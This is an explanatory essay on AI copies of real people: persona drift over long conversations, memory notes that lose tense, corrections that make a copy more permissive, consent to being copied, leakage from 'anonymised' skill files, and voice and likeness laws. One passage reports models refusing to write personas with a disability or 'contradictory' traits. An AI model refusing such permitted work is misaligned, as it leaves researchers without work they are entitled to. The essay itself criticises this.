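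However, there is evidence that a model's writing varies with the persona it plays. *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026) describes a program trained to identify which of 43 personas a model was playing from a single post or comment. It was right 32.6% of the time, against 2.3% for guessing, so the models did not all write in the same voice. Both findings can be true, because a copy of Helen could write about her usual subjects in a recognisable way and still decide about the analyst as the underlying model would.

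Human surrogates have a similar weakness. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* found that people who decide for a partner can't entirely put their own wishes aside. But S's husband and parents have different wishes, so the doctors can at least see from their disagreement that the answer is uncertain. If a hospital used one underlying model for every patient's P4, its errors would tend to go in the same direction, and doctors would have no disagreement at the bedside to alert them.

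Earp and colleagues consider this a technical problem, since developers can choose how strongly fine-tuning changes a model. A deployer can partly check whether those choices worked for a particular copy, for example by giving the same traces to two or three underlying models and asking each the same question. If the answers differ, at least some of them come from the model and not the person. Agreement is less conclusive, because models from different companies may share the same tendencies.

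### Whether a copy should refuse what its original would do

For researchers who want accurate simulations, a refusal is an error. *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) describes a model that sometimes refused to write an introduction for a persona with an intellectual disability because it treated the request as a demand for a dehumanising stereotype. Models also rejected combinations of traits they considered contradictory, such as a neurotic, disagreeable accountant, even though such people exist. These refusals protect nobody and make it harder to copy unusual people.

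The case for refusing is stronger when the copy acts for someone. Suppose Helen would backdate a report to hide a missed deadline. If she would be ashamed of it the next day, Earp and colleagues' reasoning about the needle applies, and a copy that refuses may be closer to her values than one that complies. If she would feel no shame, the copy should still refuse, because backdating the report would harm whoever relies on the date. Her willingness to deceive them doesn't make it acceptable, and a human assistant would have the same reason to refuse.

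Suppose an employee asks Helen's copy what she would do about a missed deadline, and she would probably backdate the report. He needs to know that, particularly if he is deciding whether to warn someone. If the copy answers "I would never do that" in her voice, it presents the model's values as hers. It would be more accurate for the copy to predict what Helen would do and, if someone then asks it to change the date, to refuse as itself, not as Helen.

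## How a copy and its original drift apart

A copy and its original can drift apart for four reasons. The copy can lose its character during one long conversation. The person can change while the copy stays the same. Someone can change the copy by replacing its underlying model, rewriting its memory or correcting its answers. And the person can start to follow the copy, so that the two seem to agree even as she moves away from what she used to think. These problems need different remedies. If the person has changed her mind, it helps to give the copy newer records of what she says and does, but this does little for a copy that slips into the cheerful tone of an assistant after twenty messages.

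### Losing character in a long conversation

A prompted copy's prompt starts with a description of the person, and every exchange adds more text after it. The description therefore makes up a shrinking share of the text the model uses for its next reply. This is a common explanation for drift within a conversation, though researchers have not settled the question. Training may add to the effect because it rewards agreeable answers. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which a model drifted significantly within eight rounds. It also cites the suggestion that a model left to itself settles into whatever character its training reinforced most.

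*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect in newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. The models played invented students with ADHD, a condition that observers can rate with a standard questionnaire. Each student told a friend about the school day in a 28-message conversation. After every four messages, four language models rated the latest stretch for 18 symptoms, with a maximum score of 54.

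| Help during the conversation | First rating | Last rating |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 |
| Two-sentence reminder to stay in character | 26.9 | 10.9 |
| Full description again | 26.3 | 13.2 |
| Instruction written for the symptoms that had faded | 26.6 | 18.9 |

Without help, the students lost most of their symptoms in 28 messages. The tailored instruction cut the rate of decline by 87%, but only as measured after the eighth message, when the help began. Most of the remaining decline had happened before then. The monitor that wrote these instructions also had access to ratings on the same 18 symptoms used for the score, which probably makes the method look more effective than it is. The monitor's target was the student's own first rating, so the same method would keep a copy as it started, even if the copy did not match its original from the first message.

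In *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tried to remove this drift through training. They had small open models play patients, students and chat partners with invented backgrounds, in conversations of 10 to 60 turns, and scored them in three ways. Prompt-to-line consistency is the share of a character's lines that fit its description. Line-to-line consistency is the share that don't contradict anything the character said earlier. The third score compares two sets of answers to test questions, one inferred from the conversation and the other taken from the description. One model, playing a chat partner, hardly ever contradicted itself (0.99 for line-to-line consistency), but more than a third of its lines did not fit the person it was playing (0.62 for prompt-to-line consistency).

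In reinforcement learning, a model produces replies, receives a score for each and becomes more likely to produce the kind that scores well. Here the score came from a larger language model that judged whether each line fitted the description. Compared with the untrained model, prompt-to-line consistency rose by 58.5% for chat partners, 37.6% for patients and 20.6% for students, and it stayed high in the longer conversations. The standard is somewhat subjective, since people who rated the same dialogues agreed with one another only about seven times in ten. Abdulhai and colleagues also concede that rewarding consistency may penalise justified changes. If a colleague gave Maya's copy a good reason to drop an objection, a copy trained this way might keep objecting even though Maya would have stopped.

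None of these characters was a real person with an archive of messages. *Point of Order* (2025) comes closer, with simulated speakers in civic deliberations. It measured how accurately their turns could be matched to the right speaker early and late in a long simulation. Accuracy changed by an average of 0.128 for prompted models and 0.080 for fine-tuned ones, whose later turns were often easier to match than their early ones. Fine-tuning may therefore preserve a copy's manner better than prompting does.

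How far a copy drifts probably also depends on the subject of the conversation. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) found that models strayed furthest from their usual assistant character in therapy-like and philosophical conversations, and only slightly in conversations about coding or writing. The experiment tested the models' default character, which is not an imitation of anyone, but a copy that comforts a mourner may also be harder to keep stable than one that reviews code.

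### The person changes and the copy does not

To measure how fast a copy goes out of date, researchers would have to ask the same people and the same unaltered copies the same questions at the start and again months later. No published study appears to have done this. *Identity from the Outside* also reports finding no study in which judges interacted with a copy over weeks or months to see when they noticed something wrong.

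*When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (Jia, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) simulated 500 Dutch people from survey answers they had given before 2023, then compared the simulations with the same people's answers from 2023. GPT-5.4 matched 53.1% of answers when it had a profile of the person and relevant earlier answers, and 47.8% when it had no information about the person. Because there was only one test, the results don't show how much of the error came from people changing and how much was there from the start.

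Updating a copy with the news may not be enough to keep it matched to the person it stands in for. In *Uncovering Salience-Driven Dynamics in Consumer Confidence with Generative Social Simulation*, Lin, Yin and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,034 American adults three times over eight weeks about the economy and their own finances. Depending on the question, between 68% and 85% of people gave the same answer after four weeks. The researchers simulated each participant from the first survey alone and updated the simulation with public news, including the November midterm elections and a fall in share prices. The simulations predicted very well how groups would move apart, with a correlation of 0.93 across 14 comparisons, but barely predicted which individuals would change. With each person's starting point held fixed, predicted and actual change correlated at 0.089, which is better than chance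 (p = 0.002) but of little use for telling whether a particular person has changed their mind.

Copies may also make little use of information about the date or current events. Zhang and Ma built copies of participants in a long-running study of the pandemic and gave the copies the date, the state of the pandemic or recent events. The models usually recognised this information, but it hardly affected how well they predicted the participants' answers.

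Updating a copy with news about the person's own life is more promising. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Identity Essentialism in LLM Agents with Longitudinal Life Trajectories*, simulated 100 participants in a British household survey that had questioned them in 15 rounds. After each round, they added each person's new life events to a searchable memory and retrained a small set of weights for that person. The pattern of change in the simulated answers between rounds was closer to the human pattern than it was in simulations with a fixed profile, although for one of the three models the difference could be due to chance. But the measure pools all participants' changes, so a simulation could score well by changing one person's answers when a different person had changed theirs.

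### When the copy itself changes

A copy can change even when its traces do not. Companies that offer models online replace them with new versions, and *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) notes that they can do so without notice and that the new version is not always better. Maya's copy would then answer the same prompt differently, most noticeably where she left few traces and the answer depends more on the model's own tendencies.

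Memory is another source of change. Many agents store conversations as short notes and later read only the notes. Panthi, Yeamin and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Consolidation Flattens the Temporal Shape of User Facts*, gave models pairs of statements such as "I am working at Corvida" and "I work at Corvida". In 210 of 381 pairs, the model changed the first form to the second ("The user works at Corvida") and kept the second as it was, and it never did the reverse. The note is accurate when the model writes it, but it no longer suggests that the job may be temporary. Three widely used memory systems, mem0, Graphiti and Letta, made the same change. With one writing model, mem0 also dropped the words "at the moment" from 104 of 128 notes.

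The wording of a note matters because a later model may rely on it. One model acted without checking with the user 64% of the time when a note said "works" and 40% of the time when it said "is working". Other models showed no difference or the opposite one. Panthi and colleagues studied notes about users, but a copy with a memory has the same problem. If Maya says she is taking no new clients at the moment, her copy may still be turning clients away next year. Panthi and colleagues recommend keeping the user's own words. Telling the model to preserve the tense is less reliable, since it helped some models but made two worse.

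### Who may say "she would not say that"

Corrections meant to bring a copy closer to its original can also move it further away. COLLEAGUE.SKILL (Zhou et al.) lets whoever is using the copy correct it, and the program has no way to distinguish an accurate memory of the colleague from a wish that the colleague had been easier to work with.

The original is the obvious authority on what she would say, but she may be wrong about herself. Her colleagues can see behaviour that she can't, though each of them sees only part of it. It is sensible for the original to settle questions about her opinions and reasons, and for her colleagues to report what she has done, with an example. A deployer who is neither the original nor a colleague should need evidence from one of them.

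Deployers also have a stake in how the copy behaves. Suppose Jonas's copy objects to releasing new code on a Friday, as he always did, and the team lead tells it, perhaps sincerely, that Jonas wouldn't hold up a release for something so small. After forty such corrections, the copy approves whatever the team wants to release, still in Jonas's blunt style.

Honest users can produce the same result, because they complain about some mistakes more than others. Suppose the copy wrongly objects to ten changes and wrongly approves ten. The team notices eight of the wrong objections, which delay its work, but only one of the wrong approvals. After the team corrects those nine mistakes, the copy is left with two wrong objections and nine wrong approvals. It is more accurate than before, but it now approves seven more changes than Jonas would.

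A deployer can guard against this by setting aside some questions that Jonas has answered himself and asking the copy those questions after each batch of corrections. If its answers match his less closely than before, the corrections have made the copy less like him. The deployer may have good reasons to want a copy that is politer or more permissive than Jonas, but the file should record that as the deployer's rule, not as a fact about Jonas.

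### When the person follows the copy

Maya's copy drafts messages for her all day. She reads them, finds them sensible and begins to phrase things the same way. Colleagues who have had an answer from the copy expect her to stand by it, and she usually finds that easier. If the deployer later updates the copy with her recent mail, the copy will have written some of that mail, so its own habits will be treated as evidence of hers.

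The evidence for this drift is indirect. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) describes an experiment in which 201 people chose between taking one box or two in each of five rounds. After each round, they learned what an AI system had predicted. The system always predicted one box for some people and two for others, and the two groups' choices diverged. In the two-box group, more and more people took two, so the system became more accurate without changing its predictions. In the one-box group, its accuracy stayed about the same. Some participants may just have learned which choice paid better.

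In *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins* (Poonsiriwong, Yin and colleagues, 2025), people facing a major decision talked with photorealistic, older versions of themselves that had taken one option or the other, and the conversations influenced their decisions. An employee who believes her copy knows her well has a similar reason to defer to it.

### Finding out what has changed

When a copy matches a person less well than it used to, the drop alone does not show which of them has changed. For example (the numbers are invented), a deployer builds a copy of Maya that matches 68% of her answers to a set of questions. Asked the same questions two weeks later, Maya repeats 80% of her answers. The copy, asked twice on the same day, repeats 95% of its answers. A year later, the copy matches 60% of Maya's new answers. The deployer has kept all the old answers and can make three comparisons.

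| What happened | Copy then and now | Maya then and now | Copy and Maya now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maya changed | 95% | 68% | 60% |
| The copy changed | 76% | 80% | 60% |
| Both changed | 76% | 68% | 60% |

In the first row, the copy's answers have changed no more than they vary within a day, but Maya's have changed more than her ordinary inconsistency would explain, so she needs to supply new traces. In the second row, Maya is as consistent over a year as over two weeks, so the deployer should look for a new model version, an altered memory or a bad correction. If Maya had followed the copy, the last figure would have risen, perhaps to 76%, while her agreement with her earlier self fell. An ordinary change of mind could produce the same pattern by chance. The evidence would be stronger if her answers had changed mainly on questions where she had seen the copy's answer.

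The usual practice of dividing the copy's match by the person's own consistency can hide drift. At the start, the ratio is 68 ÷ 80, or 85%. If the deployer divides the new match by Maya's consistency over the year, the first row gives 60 ÷ 68, or 88%, and the copy appears to have improved. Instead, Maya should answer the questions twice more, two weeks apart. If she still repeats 80% of her answers, the ratio is 60 ÷ 80, or 75%, down from 85%.

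The number of questions also matters. With 100 questions, a fall from 68 to 60 correct answers could mean that 16 answers went from right to wrong and eight from wrong to right. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 15% of the time. With 400 questions and the same proportions, it would do so less than 1% of the time.

The deployer also has to run the copy several times on each occasion, because some simulated people answer inconsistently. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) reports that real people moved to the other side of the scale on 8.1% of questions when asked again after ten days. Several kinds of simulated respondent did so on 14.9% to 18.1% of questions, even though their circumstances had not changed. A careless researcher would mistake this for a change of opinion.

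Once the deployer knows that the copy has changed, they can restore one part at a time, running the old memory with the new model and then the new memory with the old model. This works only if the old model still exists. Programs such as COLLEAGUE.SKILL archive a copy's files but not the model that reads them.

Drift within a conversation calls for a quicker test. *SPASM* (2026) asks a character a few questions before the conversation, for example about its motivations, and repeats them as the conversation goes on. It converts each answer r into an embedding and measures the distance from the first answer:

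drift at turn t = distance(embedding of rₜ, embedding of r₀)

A low score is only partly reassuring. Leins and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which models kept answering direct questions in character but gradually slipped out of character in free conversation. Deployers should therefore also ask someone who knows the original person to read the later parts of some long conversations.

### Whether a frozen copy is at fault

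If nobody updates Jonas's copy after he leaves, it will keep applying his old rule about limiting repeated requests, even if he decides within two years that the rule was too strict.

One view is that the copy is now wrong, because people change and a good imitation of a person should too. *Identity from the Outside* argues that the best copy would diverge from its original by changing as he would have changed with the same experiences. It need not reach the opinions Jonas actually holds, since those depend partly on events the copy never encountered, but it should react to new events as he would. A copy that cannot react to anything is a poor likeness of a living person. People who consult a stand-in also usually want to know what the original thinks today. An employee who asks Allaire's copy about a new regulation could be badly misled by an opinion Allaire formed before anyone had drafted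 the regulation.

On the other view, the frozen copy is an accurate record of Jonas as he was, and its great advantage is that people can check its answers against the dated records they rest on. A copy that developed on its own would have to guess how two years had changed him, and the results of Lin and colleagues suggest that models are bad at guessing who changes. Sometimes people also need the earlier Jonas. A team that wants to know why the payments system works as it does needs the reasons he had when he built it, and his later doubts would only confuse the answer.

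The second view is more convincing if the copy has a date and people use it for questions about that time. Jonas's old reviews can support the claim "In 2026 Jonas would have rejected this", but a copy that says "I would reject this" in his voice is making a claim about the present Jonas, who has since changed his mind and could say so if asked. The copy's material also has to match its date, because a copy that draws equally on messages from ten different years may combine opinions that the person never held at the same time. A deployer who wants a lasting record needs to keep a model whose weights nobody else can replace, or at least a file of the copy's answers from the day it was made.

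## Consent to being copied

Jonas wrote his code reviews to help colleagues fix their code, and he knew that the company kept them. His team lead still needs separate permission to turn the reviews into a copy of him, to let new hires consult it, to change its character and to keep it running for years after Jonas leaves, because someone could reasonably agree to one of these steps and refuse the next.

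| Step | What Jonas might agree to | What that leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting traces | The company may keep his code reviews | Whether anyone may imitate him |
| Building the copy | His team lead may turn the reviews into a copy | Who may consult it, and about what |
| Each kind of use | New hires may ask it about code | Whether it may answer customers or speak in his voice |
| Changes | The team may correct its technical mistakes | Whether the team may make it more lenient than he is |
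| Deletion | The company will delete the copy after a year | Whether the messages it was built from will go too |

### One signature, several permissions

Young (2026) writes in *"Hollow Pursuits" and the Right Not to Be Simulated* that "permission to know is not permission to instantiate." In the paper's *Star Trek* example, an engineer with a technical problem has the ship's computer build an interactive likeness of a specialist, Leah Brahms, from her professional records. The likeness helps him, and he becomes attracted to it. When the real Brahms visits the ship, she behaves quite differently from the likeness, and she is angry when she discovers the program. The engineer had good reason to consult her records, but nobody had asked her permission to simulate her.

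Voice actors face the same problem in their contracts. Suppose an actor's audiobook contract gives the publisher all rights in the recording. The publisher can sell the recording, shorten it or license it abroad. But to clone her voice from the recording and sell the clone to read other people's scripts, the publisher needs a permission that the contract doesn't mention.

The Beijing Internet Court decided a similar case in April 2024. A voice actor surnamed Yin had made recordings for a media company, which owned the copyright in them. The company gave the recordings to a software firm, which used them to make a text-to-speech product that sounded like her. The court held that owning the recordings did not entitle the company to license a clone of her voice, and it ordered the two firms to pay her 250,000 yuan, about $35,000.

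In the American case Lehrman v. Lovo, two voice actors allege that the start-up Lovo used their voices in a text-to-speech product without permission. In July 2025 a federal judge dismissed their trademark claims but let claims under New York's privacy and consumer-protection laws go ahead. Paubox's *What is the NO FAKES Act* lists the case as ongoing.

A better contract would specify what the clone may read, for how long, whether the actor can hear it before anyone else does, and what happens if she changes her mind. A company can delete a voice clone from its own servers, but it can't recall files that customers have downloaded or advertisements that have already run.

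### Whether copying without consent wrongs a person

A singer whose voice clone advertises a scam has an obvious complaint. It is harder to say what is wrong with a copy that deceives nobody and costs the original nothing. Young argues that such a copy can still wrong the person, and defends a "Right Not to Be Simulated". Step by step, the argument runs as follows:

1. A copy lets others question, befriend or experiment on something that responds as a particular person would, while that person is absent.
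2. People have authority over whether others may use their identity in this way.
3. Anyone who makes or uses a copy without permission overrides that authority.
4. Overriding it wrongs the person, even if they never find out and nothing bad follows.
5. Copying someone without consent therefore wrongs them, unless there is a strong enough reason to do it.

Premise 1 explains why most biography and parody raise no such problem. A reader can't ask a printed biography what its subject would do about the reader's divorce, and an impressionist's sketch follows a script. The premise does cover a chatbot that answers as the biography's subject. It also covers a parody chatbot, although few people would mistake its exaggerated answers for the person's own. In research, the premise applies when a researcher chats with one participant's copy, but not when someone reads only the average answers of 1,000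 copies. It applies especially to public figures, because anyone can build a copy of them from their interviews and books.

Premise 2 is the most doubtful, and it is hardest to defend for public figures. A prime minister has no right to stop voters from quoting her, mocking her or predicting what she will do. Biographers write about living people who wish they wouldn't, and political scientists model how named politicians will vote. So people's authority over their identity can't extend to every portrayal. A narrower premise, that people may decide who answers in their place, is more plausible. But election candidates have long rehearsed debates against a colleague who plays their opponent, and hardly anyone thinks this wrongs the opponent. It is unclear why using a copy privately would wrong the person copied if this does not.

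Premise 3 depends on what counts as permission and on how closely the copy is tied to the person. A politician who publishes her speeches invites people to read and criticise them, not to generate new ones. A research participant who agrees to an interview about her life hasn't agreed to be copied unless the researchers told her about the copy. A biographer who has the family's help with a book may still need to ask them about a chatbot. A satirical character who shares only a few traits with a real senator hardly uses the senator's identity, so its creator may not need the senator's permission.

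Young supports premise 4 with an extreme case in which someone builds a detailed copy of another person, talks to it once in private and deletes it, and the other person never finds out. Young thinks this may still be a wrong, though a weak one. Reading someone's diary and putting it back is similar. Harm alone also doesn't make an act wrong, since a parody can legitimately ruin a politician's reputation, as can a truthful biography or research that finds a public figure's policies failed.

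The obvious objection is that people often imagine conversations with their colleagues without wronging them. Young replies that a copy exists outside anyone's head and can respond. The difference is real, but it is not clear why it matters if the copy is gone a minute later. The practical case for asking permission doesn't depend on such short-lived copies, because most copies last and other people use them.

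The conclusion is only a presumption, which Young considers stronger when a copy is easy to recognise, permanent, widely shared or commercial, and when its maker has power over the person copied. Parody, biography and research can each be a reason to override it. A satirist has a good claim to copy a president for a comedy programme, but a company that sells private conversations with a copy based on the same speeches has a much weaker one.

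### The minimally viable permissibility principle

The philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm approach the question from the other side and ask when a copy is clearly acceptable. They wanted a principle that people with very different moral views could accept, and called it "minimally viable", after the product developer's term for the simplest version of a product that works. Fenwick and Jurcys (2025), in *Digital Twins Demand a New Social Contract*, take it as their starting point. A copy is permissible if it meets five conditions:

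- The person has given informed consent to its creation and continuing use.
- It does at least some good.
- The people who deal with it know that it is a copy.
- Those responsible take appropriate steps to reduce the risk of harm.
- The situation does not call for the person's own presence.

Consent is informed if the person knows who is copying them and why. Danaher and Nyholm would also let people try their copy before its release, veto it, and withdraw later, and they would require fresh consent for a new use or a significant change. If Jonas had agreed to a copy for code review, the company would have to ask him again before using it to interview applicants. Their conditions also rule out, for instance, sending a copy to listen to your spouse in the evening, because the conversation depends on you being the one who listens.

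Under the principle, meeting all five conditions is enough to make a copy permissible. This leaves open whether a copy that fails one is wrong, and whether a permissible copy is a good idea. Fenwick and Jurcys instead read the conditions as minimum requirements, which rules out an unauthorised parody chatbot. On the original reading, the chatbot's maker has to defend it on other grounds.

Some critics think the consent condition forbids harmless play. They argue that if you may throw darts at a picture of your boss, you may also build a copy of him to shout at. Danaher and Nyholm reply that a copy takes much more personal data than a picture and is harder to keep private. Their reply is convincing for a copy built from office messages, but less so for one built from your boss's published interviews and kept on your own laptop.

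Fenwick and Jurcys also report Miyahara and Shimizu's objection that the principle overlooks the value a rare talent loses when anyone can have a copy of it. Suppose a sought-after narrator licenses her voice clone to every publisher. She has consented and is paid, but her consent doesn't cover everyone the copy affects. Other narrators lose work, and a reading by her may soon seem nothing special. A defender could count these losses among the harms that the principle requires people to reduce. That would preserve the principle but make the requirement very broad, since rivals also lose work through ordinary competition.

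Fenwick and Jurcys object that the principle does not settle who owns the data or how anyone could enforce it. They want systems to keep personal data private unless the person opts in, and people to have "dominion" over the data that make up their digital identity, including the right to exclude others and to profit. Jurcys co-founded Prifina, a personal-data company, and so has a commercial interest in this proposal. Their objection is still fair, because a right to withdraw has little effect if nobody has to delete anything. Danaher and Nyholm themselves expect the condition on reducing harm to be the hardest to meet, since digital files are easy to copy and pass on.

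*Digital Dybbuks and Virtual Golems* applies the principle to copies of Holocaust survivors, and its analysis is meant as a model for other fields. By July 2026 Nyholm and Jurcys had both co-authored a different framework with Hurshman and others. It is based on weighing harm and proportionality, and "information permission" is one of four supporting values whose weight varies between fields such as medicine and entertainment. This approach fits hard cases better than a checklist does, but it may give a copied person less protection, because a deployer can argue that the benefits outweigh a missing permission.

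### The people on the other side of the messages

A right to control one's own data is difficult to apply to a conversation, because a conversation belongs to at least two people. The archive used for Wellyanto and colleagues' copy contained other people's messages as well as the lead author's. He could consent to the use of his own words, but had no obvious basis for consenting to the use of theirs.

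The problem now extends well beyond research. Wellyanto and colleagues note that commercial assistants can connect to private message archives, and that the strongest public objection to one such release was made on behalf of the other people in the conversations, who had never agreed to the connection.

People send messages with some idea of where they will go. Young draws on Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which asks whether information moves in ways that suit the setting in which people shared it. A defender of these assistants could reply that the partners gave their messages away when they sent them, since the recipient may reread a message, remember it and show it to a friend. But a friend who writes to Maya about her divorce expects Maya to read the message and perhaps mention it to her own husband. She doesn't expect software to search it whenever a client asks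 Maya's copy about marriage.

The risk to the friend depends on how the copy works. If the builder fine-tunes a model to produce Maya's replies, the friend's words mainly show what Maya was replying to. If the copy looks up old messages during a conversation, it may repeat the friend's words to a stranger. If the friend wrote often, the same archive also holds enough material for someone to build a copy of her, although she never dealt with the builder.

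Requiring permission from everyone in a ten-year archive would make it almost unusable, since some of them will be dead or impossible to find, but asking nobody treats them as if they had no stake. A reasonable compromise is to require permission from anyone whose words the copy could repeat or whose private affairs it could reveal, and to keep everyone else's messages out of the searchable store. The builder could also stop the copy from using a conversation when it talks to someone who wasn't part of it. These limits would leave the copy with less information about Maya, and it would sometimes miss a reference that she would have caught.

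### What anonymous data still gives away

A company might try to avoid these questions by asking staff to agree to "anonymised" use of their messages. In *When Agents Learn to Be You*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how much information about a person remains when software turns their conversations into a skill, the kind of instruction file that COLLEAGUE.SKILL produces. Their benchmark, AntiSkillBench, has 50 simulated people, each with a profile covering demographics, background (such as education and occupation), personality and communication style. A language model wrote 50 conversations between each person and an assistant. The person takes three turns in each conversation, for a total of 7,500 across the benchmark.

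GPT 5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash turned these conversations into skill files by three methods, one adapted from COLLEAGUE.SKILL. A language model then judged how much of each profile the file reflected. The researchers also tried four defences, including sanitisation, which rewrites each message in a neutral style and removes personal details that the task doesn't need. The table gives the results for GPT 5.4 with two of the three methods.

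| Share of the profile found in the file | One-step summary | One-step summary, sanitised | COLLEAGUE.SKILL method | COLLEAGUE.SKILL method, sanitised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic facts | 2.4% | 0.8% | 4.8% | 0.8% |
| Background | 58.0% | 53.5% | 20.5% | 24.5% |
| Personality | 75.7% | 70.0% | 71.0% | 68.3% |
| Communication style | 92.0% | 67.1% | 88.0% | 72.0% |

Facts such as age and birthplace hardly reached the files even without a defence. Personality and manner did, and sanitisation barely reduced the personality.

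Xiang and colleagues also measured how much an agent with the file wrote like the person. They counted the person's typical expressions in its text, then compared it with an agent that had no information about the person and with one that had the full profile:

gain = (rate with the file − rate with nothing) ÷ (rate with the full profile − rate with nothing)

A gain of 100% means the file worked as well as the profile. For communication style, the one-step file had a gain of 87.3%, which sanitisation cut to 6.5%. The COLLEAGUE.SKILL method had a lower initial gain of 42.0%, but sanitisation reduced it only to 27.2%.

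Another defence added false personal details after each conversation, and it removed less of the person's style from the files than sanitisation did. The remaining two defences planted a distinctive habit, one during the conversations and one afterwards. The habit can later show that someone made a skill from the person's data, but it doesn't hide anything about them. It turned up in at least 96% of the files made by two of the methods. The marking worked worst against COLLEAGUE.SKILL, the method designed for copying colleagues, where the habit turned up in 30% to 40% of files and the agents using those files never displayed it.

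Real messages may reveal less about their writers, because the model that wrote the experiment's conversations was told to make each person's questions reflect their profile in both topic and phrasing. The experiment also didn't test whether an acquaintance could recognise someone from a file. Still, it gives good reason to distrust the word "anonymised" on a consent form. A company can strip people's manner from survey data and lose nothing, but when it makes a copy, their manner and habits of judgment are what it wants to keep. If it removes Jonas's name and calls the file "strict reviewer", his old team will probably know who it is after one review. Someone who agreed to anonymised use has not agreed to be recognisable in this way, so a builder should ask specifically for permission to make a copy.

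### Laws on a living person's voice and face

Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, protects a person's name, likeness and voice, whether the voice is recorded or simulated. People can sue anyone who makes their voice available to the public without permission, or who distributes a tool whose main purpose is to produce a particular person's voice or likeness without permission.

California's AB 2602, in force since January 2025, covers contract clauses that let a digital replica do work the performer would otherwise have done in person. A court won't enforce such a clause if it lacks a reasonably specific description of the intended uses and the performer had neither a lawyer to negotiate it nor a union agreement that deals with replicas. If the audiobook reader had signed without either, a clause allowing "any use of her voice in any medium" would probably be unenforceable.

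Congress has considered a national right of this kind. The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026*, as introduced in May 2026, would let people sue someone who knowingly makes a realistic replica of their voice or appearance available to the public without authorisation. Living people could license the right but not sell it outright. A licence would have to be in writing, describe the intended uses in reasonable detail and last no more than ten years, or five for a minor, unless a union agreement covered replicas. When a licence ended, the person could stop new recordings from being made, but those already made under it could stay in use on the same terms.

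The bill exempts satire, parody, commentary, scholarship and news. It also exempts biographical works, even partly fictional ones, unless they give the false impression that the person took part. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, argued that the bill would still make it easier to suppress commentary and satire, according to Complete Music Update (2026). In committee, Senator Ted Cruz questioned the bill's protection of parody. The committee approved the bill unanimously on 18 June, as Senator Marsha Blackburn's office announced, and sent it to the full Senate with a replacement text. Cruz blocked it on the Senate floor on 30 September, as reported in Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026).

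Denmark chose to restrict deepfakes through copyright law. Mondaq's *The Danish Copyright Act* describes two provisions that the government put out for consultation in July 2025. Both would forbid making deepfakes available to the public without consent, one covering artists' performances and the other anyone's personal, physical characteristics. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026), the rules would be enforced through the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online content, under which people could report an imitation to a platform as illegal. Satire and parody would be exempt unless they amounted to misinformation that seriously endangered other people's rights or essential interests. On 1 June 2026, the European Commission's IP Helpdesk (2026) still described the law as a proposal, which the government expected to take effect a month later.

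China's Civil Code extends the protection of a person's portrait to their voice, and the Beijing court relied on this when it ruled for Yin. Under separate rules on synthetic media, in force since January 2023, services that let users edit faces or voices must prompt those users to inform the person concerned and obtain that person's separate consent. A user's acceptance of the terms of service therefore can't replace the consent of the person whose voice is being edited.

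These laws deal with how a person sounds and looks. The American bill and the Danish proposal would not cover a text-only copy of Jonas, however well it imitated his judgment. They might not cover a copy that used his voice either if it stayed inside the company, because both concern what people make available to the public. Data-protection law can cover some of these cases. In the European Union, Jonas could object that the company had collected his reviews to maintain its software and was now using them for an incompatible purpose. Without such a law, he would have to rely on his employment contract, which may say only that the company owns whatever he writes at work.

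## Copies of employees

A copy of Jonas combines his documents, his know-how and his manner. The law treats these differently, so a company that owns everything he wrote at work does not automatically own the way he reviews code. His documents are the reviews, messages and code he left on the company's systems. His know-how is what he has learned from experience, such as how to guess where a payments system will fail, and he wrote little of it down. His manner is what colleagues recognise him by, such as his blunt sentence fragments, the question he always asks first and, if the copy speaks, his voice.

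| Part of the copy | Branch of law | Usual position |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Copyright, trade-secret law, the employment contract | The company owns them |
| Know-how | Trade-secret law, which does not protect general skill and experience | Jonas may use it in his next job, but has no clear right to stop the company copying it |
| Manner | Publicity and personality rights | Jonas controls it, if enough people would recognise him |
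| Personal information in any of these | Data-protection law, where it exists | The company may use it for limited purposes |

Ownership of an employee's work can be disputed. Graves notes in a law-journal article that copyright and invention-assignment contracts can both apply to the same software and give it different owners. According to Murphy's *How Can a Departing Employee Misappropriate Their Own Creative Outputs?* (2021), employers routinely use such contracts to take ownership of what their staff create, then enforce their claims through trade-secret law after people leave.

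Know-how is harder to assign. According to *When workers become 'skills'* (Qian and Yu, 2026), it is often difficult to tell whether a skill came from the organisation's training or the worker's own development. If Jonas learned to distrust a certain kind of error during an outage at this company, he and the company could both claim some credit. But the company can build a copy without settling that question, because it can extract much of his know-how and manner from documents it already owns.

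### How COLLEAGUE.SKILL spread

COLLEAGUE.SKILL, the program used earlier to make a copy of Jonas, appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub on 30 March 2026 (Hou, 2026, *AI clones spark debate on workplace ethics*). Its developer, Zhou Tianyi, told the Chinese news outlet The Paper that he made it on a whim in less than four hours. His playful description promised "cyber-immortality" for colleagues who quit and left a mess of documents behind. Young Chinese workers already worried about their jobs turned it into a meme. City News Service's *The employee quit, but her AI clone didn't* quotes one joke, that departed colleagues had been "distilled into tokens". The workers took the term from machine learning, where distillation means training a small model to imitate a larger one, and used it for what they feared their employers would do to them.

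Industry insiders told Hou that some companies already required staff to "submit skills", the kind of file that COLLEAGUE.SKILL produces. In *When Employees Leave, Their AI Clones Carry on Working*, Luo, Tang and Han describe an intern who had to hand over such files when she left. Another had joined a technology company to write animation scripts and found that her real task was teaching a model to write them, though she could often have written them faster herself. These accounts don't show how common such demands were.

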